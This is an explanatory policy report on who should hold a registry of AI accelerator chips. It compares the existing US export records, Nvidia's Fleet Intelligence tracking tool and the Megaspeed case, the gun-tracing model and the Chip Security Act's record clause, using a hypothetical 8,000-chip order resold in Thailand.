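# Who should hold an AI chip registry: the chipmaker, the government or an independent custodian

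## What is an AI chip registry, and who holds its pieces today?

An AI chip registry is a record of the owner, location and transfer history of individual AI chips. AI policy researchers have discussed the idea since about 2023, mostly as a way to find out whether US-restricted chips have ended up in China or another country where they may not go. No government or company keeps a complete registry. Parts of one exist in chipmakers' and server builders' sales files, shipping declarations, export licence applications and data centres' stock lists, but the holder of one part usually cannot see the rest. The dispute is over whether the chipmaker, a government department (in practice the US Commerce Department) or an independent body should put the parts together.

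### Accelerators, licences and diversion

The chips in question are accelerators, processors built to train and run AI models in data centres. Nvidia sells most of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls them "AI chips" and limits the term to high-end data-centre hardware, which excludes laptop processors.

An export control is a law that stops certain goods from leaving a country, or from reaching certain people, without the government's permission. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on accelerators. It grants permission through export licences, which let a seller send a controlled item to a named user in a named country. After a controlled server has left America, shipping it from one foreign country to another (a re-export) or selling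 it on within the same foreign country (an in-country transfer) may need a separate licence.

Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on where the chips are going and who is buying. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 sellers needed a licence for about 40 countries, and anywhere in the world if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reads the rule as covering sales within those countries as well as shipments into them.

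The end-user is the organisation that operates the chip. It may not own the chip, since a data centre may lease its servers. Many data centres also rent computing time to customers who never handle the hardware.

Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its permission does not allow. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a Malaysian shell company created by a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a reseller. The chips went first to a Malaysian data centre, to deceive inspectors, and then to China. A registry that recorded only the first sale would have listed a Malaysian company as the holder of 2,400 chips in Malaysia, and that entry would have been correct on the day of the inspection.

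### What an entry would contain

A registry would have one entry per chip, listing its identity, model, owner, location, end-user and dated transfers. An entry would not cover what the chip is computing. Sastry and colleagues treat workload monitoring as a separate proposal and warn that careless versions of it would put privacy and human rights at risk.

A registry's identity field is hard to make reliable, because anyone with a label printer can copy a serial number, the obvious identifier. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the defendants allegedly got past inspectors by replacing servers that had already gone with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers.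 A better identifier is the unique cryptographic key inside each advanced chip, which the chip can use to prove which one it is. This check works only when the chip is switched on, and it takes longer than reading a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers to screen chips and the key to confirm.

A registry's designers must decide how precisely to record each chip's location. The country is enough to tell whether a chip has gone to China, but an inspector needs the building and preferably the rack. The registry also needs to record every transfer with its date, because an entry that lists only the latest owner won't show, two years later, who had the chip when it disappeared.

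### Five jobs that people run together

Running a registry involves five separate jobs. The first is supplying the data, which falls to the maker when it creates a chip, the seller when it sells one, and the operator when it moves a server. The second is keeping the data, which means storing it, controlling access and making corrections. The body that does this is the custodian, or holder. The third is checking entries against the actual hardware. The fourth is sending queries, or requests for information, as a customs officer might do about a suspicious crate, or a seller who wants to know whether a second-hand server is clean. The fifth is taking responsibility when an entry is wrong.

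A car register divides the work among several parties. The dealer or owner submits the car's details, an agency keeps them, a mechanic checks the chassis number against the record, and the police look up the plate.

The jobs of keeping, filling in and checking a chip registry can also be split easily among different parties. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would give the end-user of a randomly chosen chip 24 to 48 hours to send it to a US embassy or a similar office. BIS would keep the registry. BIS or accredited auditors (private firms approved by a government to check compliance) would draw the serial numbers, and the end-user would confirm the registry entry by producing the chip. Saying that Commerce should hold the registry therefore leaves open who would do the other jobs. Commerce could keep a list that chipmakers fill in and private firms check, or it could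 do all of that itself with a much larger staff. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

### An order of 8,000 chips

In a hypothetical example, an American chip designer sells 8,000 accelerators to an American server builder, which puts eight in each of 1,000 servers. A distributor in the United States buys the servers and sells them to a reseller in Thailand. The reseller sells them to a Thai neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out computing power, and they reach its data centre near Bangkok in March 2027. In October 2027 the neocloud sells 125 of the servers, containing 1,000 chips, to a smaller rental company elsewhere in Thailand.

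Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server builders such as Dell and Lenovo, or through distributors and resellers. There are few large distributors, but below them are many small resellers spread across the world.

The designer knows the identity of all 8,000 chips and that the server builder bought them. It may have heard who the final customer is, but it does not need to know this to make the sale.

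The server builder knows which eight chips went into each server. That record matters because everyone further down the supply chain trades in servers. The distributor's invoice will probably list 1,000 machines, perhaps with their serial numbers, but it need not list the chips. Without the builder's record, identifying the chips inside a server in Thailand means opening the machine or switching it on and querying its software.

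The distributor is the exporter because it sends the goods out of the United States. Exports to Thailand now need a licence, and to get one the distributor has to name the neocloud as end-user. The reseller knows its customer and the delivery address. The neocloud knows the most, including where each server is, which chips have failed and who is renting the rest.

When the neocloud resells 1,000 of the chips in October, only it and its buyer know about the sale. The designer might find out if the buyer asks for a warranty repair, or if the servers run monitoring software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. The distributor doesn't find out unless it asks. BIS finds out if the neocloud applies for a licence to sell within Thailand. If the neocloud sells without one, the sale is diversion, and all the files in the United States stay as they were in March, with 8,000 chips recorded near Bangkok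 when only 7,000 are still in the building.

### The records that exist now

| Record | Who makes it | What it would hold on the 8,000-chip order | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, contract and warranty files | Each seller, separately | That seller's own buyer, quantities, perhaps serial numbers | The company; BIS on request, where US law reaches |
| Licence application | The exporter (here the distributor) | The neocloud's name and the quantity it wants | BIS and the applicant |
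| Filing in the Automated Export System | The exporter or its freight forwarder | Details of the shipment, before it leaves | BIS, the Census Bureau, US Customs and Border Protection; the filer can ask for a copy |
| Customer checks by a foreign data centre | The neocloud, for the exporter | Who owns or controls the neocloud's customers | The exporter; BIS on request |
| Half-yearly Data Center Validated End-User report (abolished November 2026) | Approved data centres | Chips on site, dates received, customers | BIS |

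BIS's general record-keeping rules, *Part 762* of the US export regulations, require companies that take part in an export to keep contracts, correspondence, accounts and other records of the deal for five years and to produce them when BIS asks. A company in the United States that refuses can expect a subpoena. Foreign companies covered by the rules must also hand over their records, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS could in practice trace chips through those records without formal cooperation from the companies' governments.

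The records that Part 762 requires make a poor registry, even when companies keep them in good faith. Exporters must keep the serial number, make, model and calibre of firearms, but there is no such requirement for accelerators. A distributor that writes chip serial numbers on its packing list must keep the list, but Part 762 doesn't require it to write them down. Most warranty certificates are exempt, with an exception for guns, and so are sales summaries. A company that stores its records as digital images must be able to find them by the name of a party, by country or by document number, but an investigator trying to trace a chip in her hand has none of those.

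The five-year record-keeping period runs from the export, any known later transfer, or the end of the transaction, whichever comes last. The distributor in the example does not know about the October transfer, so if its part of the deal ended with delivery in March 2027, it may discard its records in March 2032, provided no agency has asked for them.

Licence applications and shipping declarations are closer to what a registry needs, since BIS can see both. A licence application gives the intended end-user and quantity. Exporters must declare shipments in the Automated Export System, the US government's electronic filing system, before the goods leave. The Census Bureau's rule, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, requires every party to the shipment to keep its documents for five years from the date of export.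 The filings are not public, for commercial and security reasons, and a private auditor would need a new data-sharing arrangement to use them. BIS has the authority to compare licences with shipments, but Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically anyone does so.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the November 2026 rule, BIS also expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies from China or other embargoed countries own or control those customers. These records help show who rents the chips, but not how many chips there are.

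One US programme did require a count. From October 2024, BIS offered foreign data centres a standing approval in place of a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required approved operators to report twice a year on their current inventory, when the items arrived and who received them, how they were using their computing power, and who their customers were. They could not pass chips to another company in the same country. If the neocloud had joined, its July 2027 report should have listed 8,000 chips and its January 2028 report 7,000. But the November 2026 rule removed the programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

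### Shipments are not stock

BIS already has quantities and end-users on file, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show the total sent to a customer over time, not what the customer has on site today. Part 762 does not require inventory logs. Before the November rule, Avellar and Grunewald suggested extending to others the logs that Data Center Validated End Users had to keep, but that precedent no longer exists.

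An inspector sent to Bangkok in December 2027 with a file listing 8,000 chips would find 7,000 in the racks and notice the shortfall. But if the neocloud had meanwhile bought another 1,000 chips from a different distributor under a different licence, an inspector with only the first file would count 8,000 and see nothing wrong. The inspector could detect the missing chips only by checking serial numbers, which the file might not include.

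Honest operators also produce mismatches when they replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. At that rate, the operator of an 8,000-chip hall would replace around 36 a year. A registry that did not record these replacements would accumulate false alarms, and the people checking it would learn to ignore them.

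Inspectors can catch some careless smuggling with crude checks that don't require serial numbers. For example, they would notice if the files put 8,000 chips in a building that plainly could not house or power them. But these checks would miss the sale of 125 servers out of 1,000.

### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal for a registry directly addresses this gap. Sastry and colleagues trace it to two 2023 works, one by Yonadav Shavit and one by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald. In Sastry and colleagues' version, policymakers would require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors would check to detect diversion and establish who was liable for it. Factories would give each chip a physical identifier, though how to do so cheaply without damaging the chip was still an open question. Sastry and colleagues were not very worried about unrecorded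 "ghost chips", because so few factories can make anything close to the state of the art. They were more concerned about the registry itself, and asked how a corrupt or oppressive government might use it and whether small owners could stay out of it.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a US version in 2024, expected registering chips at manufacture to be simple. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so the government would need to deal with only two or three American companies. The group expected reporting of later transfers to be hard, because US law had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. The US government could try to require such reports by expanding the rule that applies its export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, but Convergence Analysis expected allies to object.

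In the Bangkok example, creating the 8,000 entries would be easy, but recording the October resale would be difficult. The November 2026 rule makes the second task slightly easier because a lawful resale inside Thailand now produces a licence application, though an unlawful one still produces no record.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues more generally that export controls assume it is possible to check end-users and detect diversion after the sale, but provide no way to do either. Several efforts now aim to fill parts of this gap, including Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would let Commerce keep a record of exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald still describe a central registry of serial numbers and owners as something for BIS to create, and they expect that some re-exporters and foreign governments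 would not cooperate with it.

### Seven tests for any holder

Whoever ends up with the registry, the same seven things decide whether it is any good.

The first is *completeness*. The registry should include all 8,000 chips, as well as chips by other designers, chips sold before it began, and chips whose current owners want to hide them. Even a perfect list of one company's products would be incomplete.

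Whether entries are *up to date* is a separate question, and the old half-yearly reports are a fair benchmark for it. An operator had until 15 July to report on the first half of the year, so chips that left on 2 January could stay on the books for more than six months, much longer than smugglers need.

Whoever holds the records also needs a *motive to be accurate*. A neocloud that had 1,000 servers and sold 125 of them without a licence has a strong reason to keep reporting 1,000. Companies higher up the supply chain have a milder version of the same problem. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current US rules, a chipmaker or server builder is not responsible for what a reseller does with the goods unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. The rules forbid deliberate blindness, and warning signs create a duty to ask questions. But a company that earns money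 from the sale is unlikely to ask more questions than the rules require.

*Secrecy* matters because a full registry would show how much computing power each company and country has, and where it is. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator collecting compulsory reports on the use of computing power would become an unusually attractive target for commercial and foreign spies. The same concern applies almost as strongly to a registry.

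That has to be weighed against *access for enforcement*. If a customs officer has to wait three weeks to learn whether a crate of servers should be at the airport, the servers will be gone by then. A government can have data and still be unable to give it to the people it wants to do the checking, as with the filings in the Automated Export System.

*Durability* means that the registry outlives the company, administration or programme that set it up. The Data Center Validated End-User reports lasted from October 2024 to November 2026. Accelerators stay in use longer than that, and a gap in their transfer history makes it much less useful.

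The last is *accountability for error*. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong building for one of the servers that stayed near Bangkok, and BIS suspends the neocloud's next licence because eight chips seem to be missing. The neocloud needs to be able to complain to somebody who has the power to correct the entry and must do so by a deadline. It will also want to know who pays for the delay.

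## What would follow if the chipmaker held the registry?

Nvidia already runs the nearest thing to a chipmaker's registry. Its Fleet Intelligence service keeps an inventory of the accelerators a customer has enrolled, checks that they are genuine and estimates their rough location. Nvidia designed the service to help data centres spot failing hardware and first offered it as an optional extra. Since late 2026, the company has been turning it into an export-control tool.

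### Inside Fleet Intelligence

The service depends on an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each server. Nvidia's technical post of May 2026 describes the agent as read-only, meaning it reports on the machine but cannot change its settings. Nvidia has published the source code, so an operator can check what data the agent sends out. The agent reads each chip's power draw, temperature, workload level and error codes. According to Nvidia's page for the code, it also collects details of the server, such as its disks, network and drivers.

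The agent streams these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator can see its stock of chips in a portal, either worldwide or by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same site. The portal covers a good part of a registry entry. It has the chip, its model, its operator and its site, but not its previous owners.

Nvidia checks identity through attestation, a cryptographic test of whether a chip is what it appears to be. While the chip is running, the agent collects measurements of its configuration. The chip signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia, and the agent sends them to a separate Nvidia service. That service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or fail. Nvidia generates the reference values whenever it builds the chip's firmware. The check runs daily or on demand. A dummy server with copied stickers, like those in the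 alleged Super Micro scheme, could not produce the signature.

Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer generations. Operators can enrol chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but for those Nvidia has to trust what the operator's software reports. This is a serious gap because smugglers also want Hopper chips. A letter to Nvidia from the Senate Banking Committee cites a US prosecution over exports and attempted exports of H100s and H200s worth $160 million.

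The technical post does not explain how Nvidia works out where a chip is. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia estimates location from the delay in messages between the chip and its own servers, about as accurately as looking up an internet address. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the cable may take a roundabout route, but replies to servers in several places narrow the area where the chip could be.

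Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy of this kind of method at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell Thailand from China but not one Bangkok data centre from another, and the method doesn't identify who is renting the chip. A well-funded adversary might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

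### What became compulsory, and for whom

In December 2025 Nvidia called the service optional and said its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that Southeast Asian computing companies had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips.

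On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the release, which describes a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". In the Bangkok example, a BIS auditor could ask the neocloud for its Fleet Intelligence report and compare it with the licence file. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check whether the chips are still there.

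The announcement names only non-US neoclouds. It would not cover a Thai university, a telecoms company, a distributor with servers in a warehouse or any operator in the United States. Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chip models or say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not specify how it would check location during the audits.

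Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator it sells). It gave no total, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of the chips it has sold are enrolled. As a rough comparison, Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, has "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, according to the technical post, so the enrolled fleet may be smaller than Nvidia's own. The 8,000-chip order would increase the enrolled fleet by at most 8%.

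Nvidia is also not obviously the custodian here. Its servers receive the readings, but Tom's Hardware reports that it does not automatically get location data from every customer who uses the software. As the release describes the arrangement, Nvidia supplies the tool, the customer verifies and BIS audits. To hold a registry, Nvidia would also have to keep the results, link them to sales and answer queries about them.

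### Why a chipmaker is a plausible custodian

The best reason for having the chipmaker hold the registry is that it creates the chips' identities. The cryptographic key and the firmware reference values come from Nvidia, so any other custodian would need Nvidia's help to check a chip. Nvidia also knows when it has made a chip, so the initial list would take almost no work to compile.

A chipmaker can also require reports from foreign companies more easily than the US government can. Convergence Analysis expected allied governments to object if Washington ordered two foreign companies to report a sale between them. Nvidia can instead make reporting a condition of the next shipment, and buyers seem willing to accept this. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server seller with a hub in Malaysia, complained about the extra compliance that the new US rules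 bring. But he also said that if promising to install Nvidia's tool helped his customers get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

A chipmaker can also act faster than Congress. Nvidia's tracking requirement came 11 days after the Commerce Department's rule on shipments to Southeast Asia took effect on 19 November. Nvidia also stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand in response to the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it is still not law.

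Nvidia provides the tool free, so the public pays very little. The tool also warns operators about overheating chips and failing memory, which gives honest operators a reason to keep it running. Entries in such a system could be a day old, whereas under the abolished half-yearly reports they could be more than six months old.

### Lost after the third sale

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as placing the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". In the 8,000-chip order, that customer is the Thai reseller. The neocloud is one sale further from Nvidia, and the small rental company that buys 125 servers in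 October is two sales further.

Huang told senators that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export rules but can see very little after that, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a case that fits this description. After Bloomberg found servers with Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte could name the first destination because it kept its own shipping records. Malaysia's trade minister has since urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs.

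Fleet Intelligence would improve on this, but how much depends on who buys the servers the neocloud sells in October. Suppose the neocloud installs the agent in March 2027, and 8,000 Blackwell chips appear on its portal. In October it unplugs 125 servers, and 1,000 chips stop reporting. If the smaller rental company buys and enrols them, the same cryptographic identities appear under another account, and Nvidia has a dated record of the transfer, which no exporter or government holds today. A smuggler would not install the agent, and the chips would work without it.

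When chips stop reporting, Nvidia can't tell from that alone whether the cause is a power cut, a network fault or a sale. But at the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a hall of 8,000 chips loses only about 36 a year, so if 1,000 stop reporting together and don't return, Nvidia has good reason to contact the operator. This evidence is weaker for Hopper chips, because a dishonest operator could in principle alter the open-source agent to keep reporting chips that have left.

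### One list per brand

If chipmakers held the registry, there would be several registries, each with its own format and its own way of proving identity, because Nvidia could not register AMD's chips and AMD would be unlikely to want to give its sales records to its largest competitor. This may be manageable for a licensing officer, since Convergence Analysis estimated that Nvidia and AMD together had more than 95% of the market. But a customs officer inspecting a crate of mixed second-hand servers would have to find out which company to ask about each machine, then wait for each to reply. Smugglers would also learn which company kept the least careful records.

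A chipmaker can also change its policy. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence went from optional, to a condition of partner status, to compulsory for foreign neoclouds within about a year. Each change increased tracking, but Nvidia made them on its own and could reverse them the same way. It would be under pressure to do so if sales fell and a rival offered similar chips without monitoring.

Customers have another reason to hesitate besides general worries about the confidentiality of sales data. The agent measures how heavily each chip is working, and Nvidia rents out computing power through DGX Cloud, so a neocloud that enrols would be showing a competitor how busy it is.

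### Selling to the people on the list

A chipmaker that held the registry would have a financial reason not to look closely for diverted chips. It earns the same revenue whether a chip stays in Bangkok or goes on to Shanghai, and if it reports a buyer, it will probably lose that buyer's next order. It would also have a legal reason. Although the rules forbid sellers from deliberately avoiding knowledge of diversion, a seller's liability depends largely on what it knew, so holding a detailed registry would increase the chipmaker's legal risk.

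Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, has become the test case for this conflict of interest. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, and US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

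The dates matter more than the question of guilt in choosing a custodian. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in the summer of 2025, so Megaspeed stayed eligible to buy for at least five months after he knew of the investigation. Huang also acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, that began in late 2024 and that he did not report to Nvidia's board or the government.

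Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, finally stopped the sales after the company could not complete some physical inspections, Huang said. At one site, Nvidia's staff were not allowed to open certain boxes. This counts in Nvidia's favour, because the company cut off a customer that refused inspection.

Nvidia's wider defence is that it never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Before the hearings, Huang called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and claimed that it had counted every one of Megaspeed's GPUs. On 1 December he told a House panel that to his knowledge Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China" (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). Two days later he was more cautious, telling the Senate that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, that recent reports raised further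 questions and that Nvidia would continue to investigate (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

These statements may all have been honest, but nobody outside the company could check them at the time. Nvidia did the counting, judged whether the unopened boxes mattered and decided whether to keep selling. A gun shop or a bank in the same position would at least have a regulator entitled to inspect its books routinely.

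The scandal has changed the incentives for now. Lawmakers who questioned Teter came away doubting the rigour of Nvidia's compliance, and one compared its controls to those of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia has responded by announcing a chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and an oversight committee of three directors. According to Nvidia's release, the committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The reporting line to the board would matter in a case like Megaspeed, where the chief executive had a conflict. But Nvidia appoints all these people, and the post of compliance officer was vacant when the company announced it. At the Senate hearing, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with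 sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

### What Nvidia has said about tracking

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that a Grace Blackwell system is hard to smuggle because it weighs nearly two tons. Around the same time, Reuters reported that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after selling them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

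Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gives a different account of what Nvidia said in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions with him. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm or deny his account.

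Foster is one witness, and he wants the bill to pass. But his account is easy to believe, because Fleet Intelligence already does part of what the bill asks for. The two positions are also less contradictory than they look, since Nvidia can roughly locate a chip if its owner cooperates, but not if the owner has installed nothing. The public claim left out what Nvidia can do when owners cooperate, which was the part that mattered to legislators deciding whether to require cooperation. A chipmaker that held the registry would also be the main source of advice on what the registry can do, and it would have a commercial interest in that advice.

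### How American police trace a gun

The United States has long traced guns through records that sellers keep and the government requests. When police recover a gun, they send its make, model and serial number to the National Tracing Center, part of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The centre's staff ask the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler received the gun, then ask the wholesaler which dealer bought it. The dealer looks up the form that the first retail buyer filled in. Some manufacturers and wholesalers let the centre search their records directly by serial number, so staff don't have to call them.

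A gun dealer must answer a trace request within 24 hours. The National Tracing Center handles more than half a million requests a year. It can finish an urgent trace within a day, but a routine one typically takes a week or two. Since August 2022 dealers have had to keep their sales forms for as long as they stay in business, whereas Part 762 of the US Export Administration Regulations lets exporters discard their records after five years.

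US law stops the ATF from turning gun dealers' records into a register. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 forbids the agency to make rules that would move dealers' records to a government facility or set up a registration system for guns, owners or sales. Since the late 1970s, Congress has also barred it from spending money on consolidating or centralising those records. Dealers that close down must send their records to the ATF, which now holds hundreds of millions of them, but its staff may not search them electronically by a buyer's name. The 1986 act also limits the ATF to one routine inspection of each dealer a year without a warrant.

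Applied to chips, this model would leave each company's records where they are and give BIS a right to quick answers. Suppose a server from the October sale turns up in Shenzhen and BIS gets a serial number. The designer names the server builder, which names the distributor, which names the reseller, which names the neocloud. The trail ends there, much as a gun trace usually ends at the first retail buyer because federal law doesn't require private sellers to keep records when they resell. Still, BIS would have the name of the last lawful holder if every seller had recorded serial numbers, which the export rules require for guns but not for accelerators.

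Enforcement would be weaker than it is for guns. An American dealer that ignores the ATF can lose its licence, but the reseller and the neocloud are in Thailand, and the main threat against them is to cut off future chips. A bigger difference is that a gun trace begins with a gun the police already have. American officials seldom get hold of accelerators running in a Chinese data centre, so they would be lucky to get a serial number as they do in the Shenzhen example. BIS mostly needs to learn that chips have left Bangkok before anyone finds them elsewhere, which requires someone to check the stock regularly.

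Federal law bans a national gun registry because many gun owners fear that the government would use one to confiscate their weapons. No such ban covers AI chips, so Congress could give the Commerce Department the kind of list it has refused the ATF.

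## What would follow if the US Commerce Department held it?

Congress is close to letting the Commerce Department hold a registry. The Chip Security Act would require some form of proof that advanced chips sent abroad have not gone on to China or another country under a US arms embargo, and one clause would let the department keep a list of the chips. Public debate has mostly been about the proof, which may involve tracking technology, but a registry depends on the list.

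### The record clause

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the Senate version of U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Its enforcement clause would let the Secretary of Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, keep a record of the location and current end-user of each controlled product, and require export licence holders to supply the information for that record.

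Such a record could be much less detailed than a full registry. "Location" might mean a country or a rack. The record must show the current end-user but not previous ones, so in October Commerce could replace the neocloud's name with its buyer's and lose the history of the transfer. Commerce may verify ownership but doesn't have to record it. The bill also treats a computer as a controlled product in its own right, so Commerce could enter the Bangkok order as 1,000 servers without listing the 8,000 chips. Commerce could close all these gaps by regulation, but the clause doesn't require it to.

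### Who would have to supply the data

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the bill in the House. In June 2026 he offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment keeps the first two powers word for word and greatly widens the third.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
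|---|---|---|
| Keeping a record | Commerce "may" | Commerce "may" |
| Who must supply data on request | Holders of an export licence or similar authorisation | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |
| Proof that chips have not gone astray | Location verification on every exported product, within 180 days | Audits, company attestations, location signals or other methods, within one year |
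| Reporting suspected diversion | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to do it | No duty to require kill switches |
| Chips inside the United States | Not mentioned | No duty to apply the rules to them |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice |

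Under the 2025 wording, Commerce could demand data on the 8,000-chip order from the distributor, which holds the licence for Thailand. It could not use the clause to get data from the server builder, which sold to another American company and needed no licence, even though only the server builder knows which eight chips are in each server. Under the 2026 wording, Commerce could also ask the designer, the server builder, the reseller, the neocloud and probably the firm that guards the data centre.

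Commerce could also question a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The amendment exempts foundries from installing security mechanisms, but its data clause covers anyone involved in manufacture. A foundry's production count would help Commerce check the designer's figures.

The wider clause may still not cover older chips. It applies to a product "being exported", re-exported or transferred, so it is doubtful whether Commerce could demand data on a chip that reached Malaysia in 2024 and has not moved since. Commerce could check on that chip, because its verification power covers chips that have already left the United States, but it might have to do so without the owner's help.

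The amendment's exclusion for chips in the United States provides only that nothing in the amendment *directs* the Secretary to apply its rules to them, which is not a ban. But the power to demand data covers only chips going abroad, so companies could not be compelled to supply data for a domestic list. A smuggler who bought servers in Texas through a shell company and shipped them out under a false label would probably never appear in the record. The exclusion also protects American companies from having to report their own data centres to the government, which is presumably its purpose.

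The amendment also has provisions on confidentiality, administrative procedure and countries that restrict sending data abroad.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us. Huizenga tried in June to add the text to the House defence bill, but his amendment seems not to have reached the floor. The only Huizenga amendment in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists the floor amendments, concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The House passed the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

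The Chip Security Act also had a route through the Senate. In mid-July, Senate leaders put it and two related bills into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior members agree on in advance. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) called this a big win for China hawks and noted that the administration had not taken a public position on the bills. Democrats had just blocked debate on the Senate's defence bill over its cost and the Iran war, so the two chambers had to settle the final text in private negotiation.

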